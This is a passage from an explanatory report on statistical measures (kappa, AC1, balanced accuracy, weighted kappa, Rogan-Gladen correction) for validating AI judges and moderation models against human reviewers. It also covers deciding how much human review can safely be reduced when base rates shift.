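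Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), and its kappa (0.42 against 0.38) and AC1 (0.87 against 0.80), calculated from the same counts, are also higher. Judge A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). If people stopped reviewing the responses the judge passed, they would miss 20 violations with Judge A and 36 with Judge B.

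Their main argument concerns comparisons between AI systems. When a judge measures how often two systems break a rule, the gap it reports equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, called Youden's J, rises and falls with balanced accuracy, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true gap. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. The simulation didn't include kappa.

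The argument is weaker for rare violations because false alarms also add noise. If two systems break the rule 1% and 2% of the time, the measured gap is about 25% larger with Judge A than with Judge B, but the sampling error is about 31% larger. Judge B would therefore separate the two systems slightly better, despite its lower balanced accuracy. The simulated rule-breaking rates ran from 1% to 50%, so most were far above the 2% in the worked example.

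Kappa is easier to defend than Collot and colleagues allow. Their objection holds when the true labels are known, but often they are not, as with the ten clinicians who could not agree on which documentation errors were genuine. If neither set of labels can be treated as the truth, it makes sense to use a measure that treats the two raters alike. The two approaches are also closer than the dispute makes them seem, because kappa equals Youden's J when a model flags exactly as many cases as the reviewers do. In the worked example, J is 0.58 and kappa is 0.45. They differ because the model flags 316 messages, while the reviewers find 200 violations.

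All three coefficients leave out information that matters when deciding about human review. The table compares the worked example with three other hypothetical models that judge the same 10,000 messages.

| Model | Violations missed, of 200 | Harmless messages flagged | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80 | 196 | 97.2% | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
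| Flags sparingly | 141 | 0 | 98.6% | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Flags freely | 4 | 3,920 | 60.8% | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Passes everything | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The model that flags sparingly misses 61 more violations than the one in the worked example, but it has the same kappa because it raises fewer false alarms. The model that flags freely has the same balanced accuracy as the one in the worked example, although reviewers who checked only flagged messages would have to read 4,116 instead of 316. AC1 is lowest for the model that misses the fewest violations.

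The best model depends on how much harm a missed violation does and how much a check costs, so a coefficient alone can't identify it. A team screening for threats of violence might well accept a model that requires 4,116 checks a week but misses only four cases. If the team had required a kappa of at least 0.4, it would have rejected that model and accepted the one that misses 141.

### Scores with an order

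Kappa as described so far treats every disagreement alike. On an essay marked from 0 to 3, a difference of one point would count as much as a difference of three. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives larger disagreements a larger penalty. It keeps the form of the calculation with disagreements:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty if the scores were unrelated).

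With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores, so a two-point difference has a penalty of 2. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of that distance, so the same difference has a penalty of 4. Researchers who study automated essay scoring mostly use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

Suppose a person and a model each mark the same 100 essays.

| Person's score | Model gives 0 | Model gives 1 | Model gives 2 | Model gives 3 | Total |
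|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 22 | 33 | 30 | 15 | 100 |

They give the same score to 18 + 22 + 20 + 10 = 70 essays, differ by one point on 29, and differ by two points on one. Unrelated scores with the same totals would match on 26.65% of essays, so unweighted kappa is (0.70 − 0.2665) / (1 − 0.2665) = 0.59.

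With linear penalties, the observed total is 29 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 31, or 0.31 per essay. Unrelated scores would have an average penalty of 1.11, so linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.31/1.11 = 0.72. With quadratic penalties, the observed total is 29 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 33, or 0.33 per essay. Unrelated scores would average 2.004, so QWK is 1 − 0.33/2.004 = 0.84.

The quadratic figure is the highest because large errors would account for most of the penalty if the scores were unrelated, and this model makes almost no large errors. Quadratic weighting is sensible if one-point errors hardly matter, but they matter a great deal at a pass mark. If students need a 2 to pass, the model passes five essays that the person failed (four with a 1 and one with a 0) and fails five that the person passed, so ten students in 100 get a different result. The pass counts and mean scores don't show this, since the person and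 the model each pass 45 essays and their means differ by only 0.03 points.

An organisation with a pass mark should therefore also analyse the scores as pass/fail decisions. Here the two agree on 90% of those decisions, with a kappa of 0.80.

### Alpha, AC2 and the intraclass correlation

Three other coefficients for ordered scores appear often in validation reports. One is Krippendorff's alpha, which also equals 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but the expected disagreement is calculated from all raters' ratings pooled together. Alpha accepts any number of raters and doesn't require each one to judge every case, so it suits a moderation team whose members see different messages. It has versions for unordered categories, ordered categories and numerical scores.

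AC2 is the weighted form of AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends it for ordered or numerical scores with skewed distributions. AC2 estimates chance agreement the same way AC1 does, so it has the same weakness when almost every case receives the same score.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from the raters. It suits numerical scores, particularly when an organisation wants to know how much it would gain by averaging the scores of two or more raters. Some versions measure only consistency and ignore a constant difference between raters, so a model that marks every essay one point too low could get a perfect result. A report should therefore state which version it uses.

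The choice between these measures hardly matters for the essay table. Alpha for numerical scores and the simplest intraclass correlation are both 0.84, the same as QWK, and AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.88. The measures differ more when there are many raters, missing scores or very lopsided distributions.

Correlation is a poorer choice than kappa for checking whether an LLM can replace human reviewers, because it ignores constant harshness or leniency. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers that three people had each marked 0, 0.5 or 1. They describe a hypothetical judge that always marks 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 54 judges they tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also passed a test of whether they agreed with people as well as people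 agreed with each other.

### Where the thresholds come from

The most common labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch, who proposed them in 1977. A kappa from 0 to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Researchers still apply the labels to AI, as Han and colleagues did when describing their judges.

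The bands don't account for how serious an error is or specify how to weight disagreements. Agreement on the same 100 essays is "moderate" without weights (0.59), "substantial" with linear weights (0.72) and "almost perfect" with quadratic weights (0.84). The radiology review warns against applying the bands to AC1 at all. Doing so would put the rule that catches no violations in the "almost perfect" band.

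Essay scoring has more specific rules, which Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. A model's QWK with human scores should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers. The average machine score should differ from the average human score by no more than 0.15 standard deviations. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain 0.70 as the point at which the model accounts for about half of the variation in scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. This convention is based on explained variation, not on the number of students who would receive the wrong result.

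The model in the essay table passes two of these tests easily, with a QWK of 0.84 and a standardised difference of 0.03. It also passes the comparison with human markers unless their own QWK is above about 0.94. But a far worse model could also pass the first test. With the same totals for each score, a model could be one point off on 59 of the 100 essays and still have a QWK of 0.71. At worst, 56 of those errors would fall across the pass mark, so more than half of the students would get the wrong result. No real model is likely to behave like that, but the example shows that a QWK of 0.70 guarantees little about pass/fail decisions.

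Casabianca and colleagues examine an alternative, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It measures how well the model predicts an essay's true score (the average that many human markers would give), compared with predicting the overall mean for every essay. Estimating it requires a sample of essays with at least two human scores each. They mention one test item with a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised difference of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. QWK and PRMSE can't differ that much when calculated from identical scores and essays, so rounding or different samples probably explain part of the gap. Still, the item did well on the usual statistics and poorly on PRMSE.

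### How high a QWK can go

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, describes another difficulty with thresholds based on human agreement. Errors in the human scores limit a model's QWK, just as they limit its agreement rate. Researchers often treat the QWK between two human markers as the practical limit, but many test a model against the average of two markers' scores. An average contains less error than a single score, so it is easier for a model to agree with.

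Uto assumes that every human score is the true score plus a random error, and that different markers' errors are unrelated and average zero. The reliability of one marker, *r*, is the share of the variation in that marker's scores that comes from real differences between essays. The average of two markers then has a reliability of *R* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*). A model that always gives the true score has a QWK of about √*R* when compared with that average, and a model whose errors are as large as one human marker's has a QWK of about √(*r* × *R*).

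Suppose *r* is 0.70. Two human markers will then have a QWK of about 0.70 with each other, and *R* is 0.82. The highest possible QWK for a model is about 0.91, and a model as accurate as one human marker should reach 0.76. A model with a QWK of 0.72 would therefore exceed the QWK between the two markers while being less accurate than either of them. A model at exactly 0.70 would satisfy the 2012 rules on QWK even though its error variance would be about 60% larger than a human marker's.

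Uto checked the formulas on simulated sets of 1,000 essays marked from 0 to 10. When each marker's errors had a standard deviation of two points, a model that gave every essay its true score had a QWK of 0.89, close to the predicted 0.90. The two simulated markers had a QWK of 0.68 with each other, and the estimate for a model as accurate as one marker was 0.75.

If the reference is a single marker's scores, as in the essay table, the limit is √*r*, or 0.84 when *r* is 0.70. The model in the table would already have reached that limit. Exceeding it would suggest that the model was copying that marker's mistakes.

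These limits show what a model can achieve given the quality of the human scores, not what students or users need. If markers are careless, the standard for matching one of them falls. In Uto's simulation, when markers made errors of three points, a model needed a QWK of only 0.56 to be as accurate as one marker. The calculation also depends on the markers' errors being unrelated. If all of them undervalue an unusual style of writing, their scores will look reliable, and a model that has the same bias will seem close to perfect.

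### Errors that every coefficient can hide

Every coefficient here uses the same table of model answers against reference answers, so none can correct errors in that table or replace blind review. If the reviewers in the worked example see the model's answers first and catch only 13.6% of its errors, scoring the model against their labels raises its kappa from 0.45 to 0.94 and its balanced accuracy from 0.79 to 0.98.

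Like an overall agreement rate, an overall coefficient can hide differences between types of case. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises calculating kappa separately for each category. The same advice applies to languages, regions and types of user. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 messages in the worked example are in less common languages, and the model catches two of the 20 violations there and 118 of the 180 in the rest. The overall table is unchanged, so kappa is still 0.45, but if the false alarms are spread evenly, kappa within the less common languages is 0.08.

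## How a change in the base rate makes past agreement misleading

An agreement rate depends on the cases as well as the model. If violations become more common, an unchanged model can miss several times as many of them while its agreement rate barely changes. An organisation that reduced review because of a past agreement rate therefore has to work out what that rate implies for its current cases.

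### Agreement at different base rates

The model agrees with the reference judgment when it flags a violation or passes a harmless message, so

agreement = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

In the worked example this is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9724.

Suppose violations rise to 10% of messages, and the new ones are as easy to spot as the old ones. Agreement becomes 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.98 = 94.2%. The table shows the same model's results on 10,000 messages at this base rate, the original one and a much lower one.

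| Base rate | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97.9% | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| Violations missed | 8 | 80 | 400 |
| False omission rate | 0.08% | 0.83% | 4.3% |
| Messages flagged | 212 | 316 | 780 |
| Flags that are false alarms | 94% | 62% | 23% |
| Kappa | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

When the base rate rises from 2% to 10%, agreement falls by three points and the number of violations the model misses rises from 80 to 400 a week. Kappa still goes up, because the agreement expected by chance drops from 95.0% to 83.8%. A team that relied on kappa would conclude that the model had improved from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement.

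At a base rate of 0.2%, only 12 of the 212 flagged messages are violations. Reviewers who check flagged messages would overturn 94% of those flags and might well think the model had broken, even though it is catching violations and passing harmless messages at the same rates as before.

Each extra percentage point of violations changes agreement by sensitivity minus specificity, which is −0.38 points here. If both rates were 95%, agreement would be 95% at every base rate, but the model would miss 10 violations per 10,000 outputs at a base rate of 2% and 50 at 10%. If sensitivity were higher than specificity, agreement would rise with the base rate even as the model missed more violations. So a steady agreement rate isn't evidence that the number of misses is steady. Medical testing has the same problem. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* concludes from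 tuberculosis testing that, whatever a test's sensitivity and specificity, how common the disease is determines how many cases the test misses.

### When only the base rate changes

The calculation above assumes that violations became more common without changing in kind, which statisticians call label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. From August it flags about 0.1% of patients, then suddenly 5% in January. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, only its frequency has changed, and the model's sensitivity and specificity should still hold.

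The assumption is reasonable when the condition being detected causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms. It is less safe in content moderation, because people who break the rules can change how they write.

### When the cases become harder

Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients, a problem they call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and tests make most of their errors on people close to the line between healthy and ill. A study that compares very ill patients with healthy people includes few borderline cases, so the test looks more accurate than it will be in ordinary use.

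One hypothetical example is a test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study comparing infected patients from a hospital clinic with orthopaedic patients, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of the people tested in the general population are infected, agreement falls from 97% to 90%, and the share of infections missed rises from 3% to 28%. Adjusting the hospital result for the base rate would not have predicted either change, because the adjustment assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 97%, which gives 97% agreement and 3% of infections missed at any base rate.

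The effect also appears in some real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant link between how common a disease was and the test's sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. Similarly, whatever makes violations more common may also make them easier or harder to recognise, so sensitivity and specificity may change with the base rate even though their definitions do not depend on it. This matters for the argument of Collot and colleagues, who prefer balanced accuracy partly because they treat the two measures as independent of the base rate.

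A wave of crude spam would probably raise a moderation model's sensitivity, while a campaign designed to evade the model would lower it. Suppose the 800 additional violations in the worked example come from an evasive campaign and the model catches only 30% of them. Its overall sensitivity drops to 36%, and it misses 640 violations a week instead of 400. Agreement is 91.8%, only 2.4 points lower than if the model caught the new violations at the same rate as the old ones.

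Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found a similar pattern in an AI judge that checked a food-ordering agent. The judge was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than problems that involved several turns, such as losing track of what was in the customer's cart. An organisation that validated this judge on short exchanges would overestimate how well it handles long ones. However, the ratings of what the judge caught are rough, and in one batch people identified only nine recurring problems. The automated check caught two of them.

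### A judge whose agreement did not carry over

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides a better-measured case. An AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, assessed two smaller models' answers to the same biology questions, and Fiedler compared its verdicts with the answer key. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejected. The last row of the table applies the agreement formula to Fiedler's figures.

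| | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B | Answers by Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 97.5% | 74.6% |
| Judge's specificity | 55.3% | 43.5% |
| Agreement with the answer key | 86% | 67% |

A team that validated the judge on Qwen's answers and adjusted only for Gemma 3's higher share of correct answers would have expected agreement of about 88%. Actual agreement was about 20 points lower, even though the subject, questions and judge were the same. On mathematics questions, agreement was more consistent, at about 87% for one model and 85% for the other.

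The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, whereas the key scored only the final answer, so some of the judge's apparent errors may have been fair rejections of poor reasoning that led to a correct answer. A team using the judge to estimate how many answers were correct would still have got the wrong number.

### When the mix of groups changes

Overall sensitivity can also fall when the mix of groups changes, even if nothing changes within any group. In the earlier example of languages, the model caught two of 20 violations in less common languages, which made up a tenth of the messages, and 118 of 180 in the rest. Suppose less common languages grow to half of the messages, while the base rate stays at 2% in both groups and the model performs as well in each as before. Missed violations rise from 80 to 124 a week, but agreement falls only from 97.2% to 96.8%, which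 few managers would notice.

The accuracy of medical tests also varies between subgroups. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) found that, among 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test, age, the study setting and the result of a test for human papillomavirus were each linked to the smear's sensitivity or specificity. The published accuracy of such a test is an average over the patients in the study, so a clinic with a different mix of patients should expect a different average.

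### Estimating the new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, an organisation can estimate the new one without any new human labels. It needs the model's flag rate, the share of all messages that it flags, which comes from true violations and false alarms:

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

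This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Its denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.58 for the model in the worked example.

Suppose the model flagged 3.16% of messages when reviewers last checked everything, and now flags 7.8%. The estimated base rate is (0.078 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.58 = 10%. The organisation can then calculate the rest of the table above, including the 400 missed violations and the 94.2% agreement rate, before anyone reviews a message.

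The estimate is only as accurate as the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both. If the two rates come from the full review of 10,000 messages, which included 200 violations, the 95% interval for the new base rate is about 8.6% to 11.7%. If they come from a random sample of 500 messages in which the model caught six of ten violations, the interval is about 6% to 17%.

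The interval in the second case is wide mostly because the sample has only ten violations. Lee and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number of human labels between violations and harmless messages to get the narrowest interval. In this example, the best ratio is about 2.6 harmless messages to each violation, compared with 49 to 1 in the random sample. Dividing 500 labels that way would make the interval little more than half as wide. Finding the extra violations is difficult because the team can't take them from the messages the model flagged, since that would make the model's sensitivity look perfect.

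### Why other shortcuts fail

A team can't correct the new flag rate by simply subtracting the old error. The model flagged 3.16% of the original 10,000 messages, when 2% were violations, so it overestimated the rate by 1.16 points. Subtracting 1.16 points from the new flag rate of 7.8% gives about 6.6%, but the true rate is 10%.

Another shortcut is to apply the old violation rates for flagged and passed messages to the new totals. Reviewers had found that 38% of flagged messages and 0.83% of passed ones were violations, which gives an estimate of only 3.7%. But both rates depend on the old base rate, and a flag is much more likely to be right when violations are common.

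Lee and colleagues tested these approaches in simulations where a judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed fixed but the share of correct answers differed between the old labelled data and the new data. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

### More categories, and models that give probabilities

Moderation models often sort messages into several categories, such as spam, threats and harmless. Lipton and colleagues' black-box shift estimation extends the same calculation to any number of categories. It starts with a table showing how often the model gives each label to messages in each true category, then solves for the mix of true categories that would produce the labels the model is giving now. With two categories, it gives the same answer as the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

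Three assumptions are necessary: cases within each category look the same as before, every category that occurs now also occurred in the old labelled data, and the model can tell the categories apart. A new kind of abuse breaks the second assumption if it fits no existing category, and may break the first if it does fit one.

If the model gives a probability for each message, there is more information to use. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, described a procedure that estimates the new base rate and corrects the probabilities together:

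1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Adjust each message's probability to the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new estimate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

The adjustment can be large. A message that has a 30% probability of being a violation when the base rate is 2% has a 70% probability when the base rate is 10%. A model that keeps using its old probabilities will therefore pass many messages it should flag.

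Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, the procedure gave an average estimate of 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for the method based on a table of errors. They built that table from the network's training data, where a model usually makes fewer errors, which may explain part of the difference. Correcting the probabilities raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached with the true base rate.

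This procedure also assumes label shift, and the original probabilities must be reasonably accurate. For example, about 30% of the messages given a 30% probability at the old base rate should have been violations. An overconfident AI model will give a misleading estimate.

### When the correction makes things worse

None of these methods can detect a change in sensitivity from the flag rate alone. The table shows the Rogan-Gladen estimate for each of the three changes described above, calculated with the old sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 98%.

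| What changed | Messages flagged | True violations | Estimated violations | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 780 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| The base rate, with harder violations | 540 | 1,000 | 586 | 640 |
| More messages in less common languages | 272 | 200 | 123 | 124 |

In the last row, there are as many violations as before, but the model misses more of them. It therefore flags fewer messages than the original 316, and the estimate wrongly indicates that violations have become rarer.

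Fiedler's biology test shows the same failure with real models. The judge accepted 66.7% of Gemma 3's answers, although 76.6% were correct. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers gave 41.7%, which more than tripled the error. The correction also made Gemma 3 appear far worse than Qwen, when Gemma 3 was slightly better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of items to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and it acknowledges that this requires the error rates to be the same throughout.

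Calculating the correction separately for each group solves the language problem in principle, but the results are unstable for small groups. The model's sensitivity in less common languages is 10%, so J is only 0.08. If the team estimated specificity there as 97.9% instead of 98%, its estimate of the base rate would fall from 2% to 0.8%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether AI systems recommend items that are really in a catalogue, had this problem. Its labelling was not blind, and for one film catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labelled examples and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

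The estimate can fall below zero whenever the flag rate is lower than the team's assumed false alarm rate. At a base rate of 0.2%, the model in the worked example flags 2.1% of all messages, barely more than the 2% of harmless ones it flags by mistake. If the team estimated specificity at 97.8%, the assumed false alarm rate would be 2.2% and the estimate would be negative. Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, but that zero should not be taken as evidence that there are no violations.

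The correction cannot be calculated if a model never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues describe an automated check that passed all 100 test conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. Its sensitivity was zero and its specificity 100%, so J was zero and the formula was undefined. Much of the problem was in the software around the judge. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the check did not use those notes. It failed a conversation only for a technical error or a broken fixed rule.

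### Using new human labels

The safest response to a suspected change is to have people label a random sample of the new cases. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends combining such a sample with the model's judgments through prediction-powered inference. Like Kim's method, this uses a small human sample to correct the model's average over all the new cases. It resembles the shortcut of reusing the old error, but it estimates the error from the new cases, so it doesn't matter whether the base rate, the difficulty or the mix of groups has changed.

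In Fiedler's biology test, a version of this method estimated that 80.5% of Gemma 3's answers were correct, much closer to the true 76.6% than the borrowed correction. It needed human labels for each model's answers, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimate can reuse old ones. Lee and colleagues are right that their estimate is less distorted by a change in the base rate when all the labels are old. But for an organisation deciding whether to leave cases unreviewed, the effort of labelling a new random sample is usually small compared with the harm of wrongly assuming that sensitivity has not changed.

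An AI judge's scores still need correction when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated studies that used an AI judge to compare groups that did not differ. With ordered ratings, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when the judge's quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, in the "almost perfect" band. With yes/no judgments, a higher kappa reduced false findings but did not eliminate them.

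### What to record

An agreement rate alone is not enough to predict agreement at a new base rate. At a base rate of 2%, 97.24% agreement is consistent with any sensitivity from 0% to 100%. If the base rate rose to 10%, agreement could therefore be anywhere from 89.3% to 97.5%, and the model could be missing every violation or none.

Adding the old flag rate settles the matter. The share of all messages that are violations the model caught is

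(agreement rate + base rate + flag rate − 1) / 2,

which in the worked example is (0.9724 + 0.02 + 0.0316 − 1) / 2 = 1.2%, or 120 of the 10,000 messages. The other three counts follow by subtraction, provided that all three figures describe the same messages. An organisation that still has these figures can rebuild its old results even if it reported only agreement. For new reviews it should keep:

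- the counts of violations flagged, violations passed, harmless messages flagged and harmless messages passed, both overall and for each language, region or type of violation;
- how it chose the messages, including the share of flagged and of passed messages that people checked, so that it can scale the counts up to the whole population;
- whether the reviewers could see the model's answer;
- the model's flag rate for all messages in the same period, and its probabilities if it gives any;
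- the dates and the versions of the model, its instructions and the policy.

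## How many errors may be let through

An organisation can't use any agreement rate to justify cutting human review until it has decided how many errors are tolerable, even if it has a full record of its model's errors. Agreement of 99% means 100 wrong judgments in 10,000. That may be fine for a model that sorts newsletters from other mail, but it would be intolerable if each wrong judgment led to an innocent person being reported to the police.

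### Deming's break-even rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of his book *Out of the Crisis*, derives a limit from two costs. One is the cost of checking a single item, *k*₁, and the other is the cost of letting a single bad item through, *k*₂. Checking every item costs *k*₁ per item. Checking none costs the error rate times *k*₂ per item, on average. The two are equal when

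error rate = *k*₁ / *k*₂.

Checking everything is cheaper when the error rate is above this break-even rate, and checking nothing is cheaper when it is below. If the error rate is stable and known, checking only some items is never the cheapest option, because checking a sample provides no new information about the rest.

Deming describes a television manufacturer that tested every incoming circuit at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing would break even if 1% of the circuits were bad. Only one or two in 10,000 were, so the company was spending 30 cents to avoid an average loss of less than half a cent. With 60 circuits in each set, the waste was almost 10% of the manufacturing cost.

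In the worked example, people would have to read 9,684 passed messages a week to find the 80 violations among them, a rate of 0.83%. At 50 cents a message, that costs $4,842, or about $60 for each violation found, so the review is worth paying for only if a missed violation does more harm than that. If the harm is $40, the break-even rate is 1.25%, which is above the actual rate, and the organisation should not check the passed messages. If the harm is $100, the break-even rate falls to 0.5% and it should check them all.

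The flagged messages need a separate calculation. Checking all 316 costs $158 and saves 196 harmless messages from removal, so checking is worthwhile if wrongly removing a message does more than about 81 cents of harm. A manager who instead compared the overall disagreement rate of 2.76% with the 1.25% limit would conclude that every message needed a check.

The hardest part is putting a dollar value on harm. Deming himself calls the business lost through dissatisfied customers impossible to estimate, and the fear that a threat causes is even harder to value. The rule is still useful in reverse. An organisation that stops checking the passed messages is in effect valuing each missed violation at less than $60, and its managers can ask whether they think that is right.

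The rule also assumes that a check finds the error. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of errors, checking saves money when the error rate times *d* exceeds *k*₁ / *k*₂. In Deming's example of a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. The break-even rate is one in 2,000, so he recommends checking everything. But he also reports that checkers in such work find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best. At one error in 1,000, a checker who finds half of the errors saves an average of 25 cents per transaction, which is what the check costs.

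Poor reviewers therefore weaken the case for review, but improving the review may be better than reducing it. For critical work, Deming suggested having two people do the calculation separately and using a machine to compare their results, which is a form of blind review.

### When the error rate is not stable

An average can fall below the break-even rate while some weeks are far above it. For example, there might be nine ordinary weeks and one in which a campaign raises the base rate to 10%, so that the model misses 400 violations. Over the ten weeks, 1.16% of passed messages are violations, which is below the break-even rate of 1.25%. But in the campaign week, leaving the passed messages unchecked does $16,000 of harm, at $40 per violation, and checking them would have cost $4,610.

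Deming would stop routine inspection only when past records show that even the worst batch will probably fall below the break-even rate, or that the process is stable with an average below it. Even then, he would keep checking some of the incoming material. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology in manufacturing, tested the rule on several factory cases and found that it matched good practice. In several of them, the process never became good enough to end full inspection.

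When quality is unpredictable, Deming recommends rules from a 1982 dissertation by Joyce Orsini. Under these rules, a team checks everything if an undetected error costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than 10 times as much. In between, the team checks 200 items from each batch and accepts the rest only if all 200 are good. A $40 violation costs 80 times as much as a 50-cent check, so the moderation team would read 200 passed messages a week. At an error rate of 0.83%, it would find at least one violation about 81% of the time and then have to read the rest. A team that could show its error rate was stable would avoid that work.

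### Three standards for an acceptable model

Costs are one basis for a limit. Organisations also argue over what to compare the model with, and there are three common answers.

An absolute limit caps the number of errors, for example at 50 missed violations a week. The best argument for it is that a missed threat does the same harm whether a person or a model missed it, so the old system's performance is no excuse. Factory inspectors set such a limit when they choose an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst long-run error rate that a sampling scheme treats as satisfactory. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) says that choosing an AQL does not give a supplier the right to deliver any defective item. But an absolute limit can block a model that makes fewer errors than the people it would replace.

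Non-inferiority avoids that problem by requiring only that the model be at most slightly worse than human review. The term comes from drug trials, where the largest acceptable shortfall is called the margin. An organisation might accept a model that catches violations at a rate up to five percentage points below that of its reviewers, provided it chose that margin before seeing the results. The argument for this standard is that the alternative to the model is a team of people who also make mistakes. Meta makes this kind of argument when it says that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans.

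The lack of a significant difference does not show non-inferiority. If blind reviewers catch 350 of 500 violations and the model catches 345 of another 500, the gap is one point and could easily be chance. But the 95% interval runs from 4.7 points in the model's favour to 6.7 points against it, so a shortfall larger than five points remains possible. With 2,000 violations in each group and the same catch rates, the worst plausible shortfall is 3.9 points, so the model passes the five-point limit.

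A non-inferiority test is also only as strict as the human review used as its benchmark. Anthropic's classifier would easily pass a comparison with the paid testers, yet it allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. If an organisation compares each new model only with the previous one, five replacements could each lose five points, leaving the last model 25 points below the original reviewers. The organisation should keep the original human results as the benchmark.

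Under the outcome standard, a model is judged by whether people end up better off, regardless of how often it agrees with reviewers. A model may disagree with reviewers because the reviewers are wrong, and it may prevent harm by acting sooner or by freeing staff for harder cases. Researchers in the Swedish breast screening trial, covered in a later section, followed women to count the cancers diagnosed between screenings. Outcome evidence is the most relevant kind when an organisation can get it. But outcomes can take years to appear, measuring them requires a comparison group, and many victims of a missed violation never report it.

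The three standards can lead to three different decisions. In the table below, human reviewers remove violations after a delay. Both models hide flagged messages at once, and reviewers then restore the harmless ones. Model A is the model from the worked example. Model B misses fewer violations, but the ones it misses spread more widely.

| | Human review | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed, of 200 | 60 | 80 | 62 |
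| Views of each missed violation | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| Views of each caught violation before removal | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total views of violations | 44,000 | 40,000 | 49,600 |

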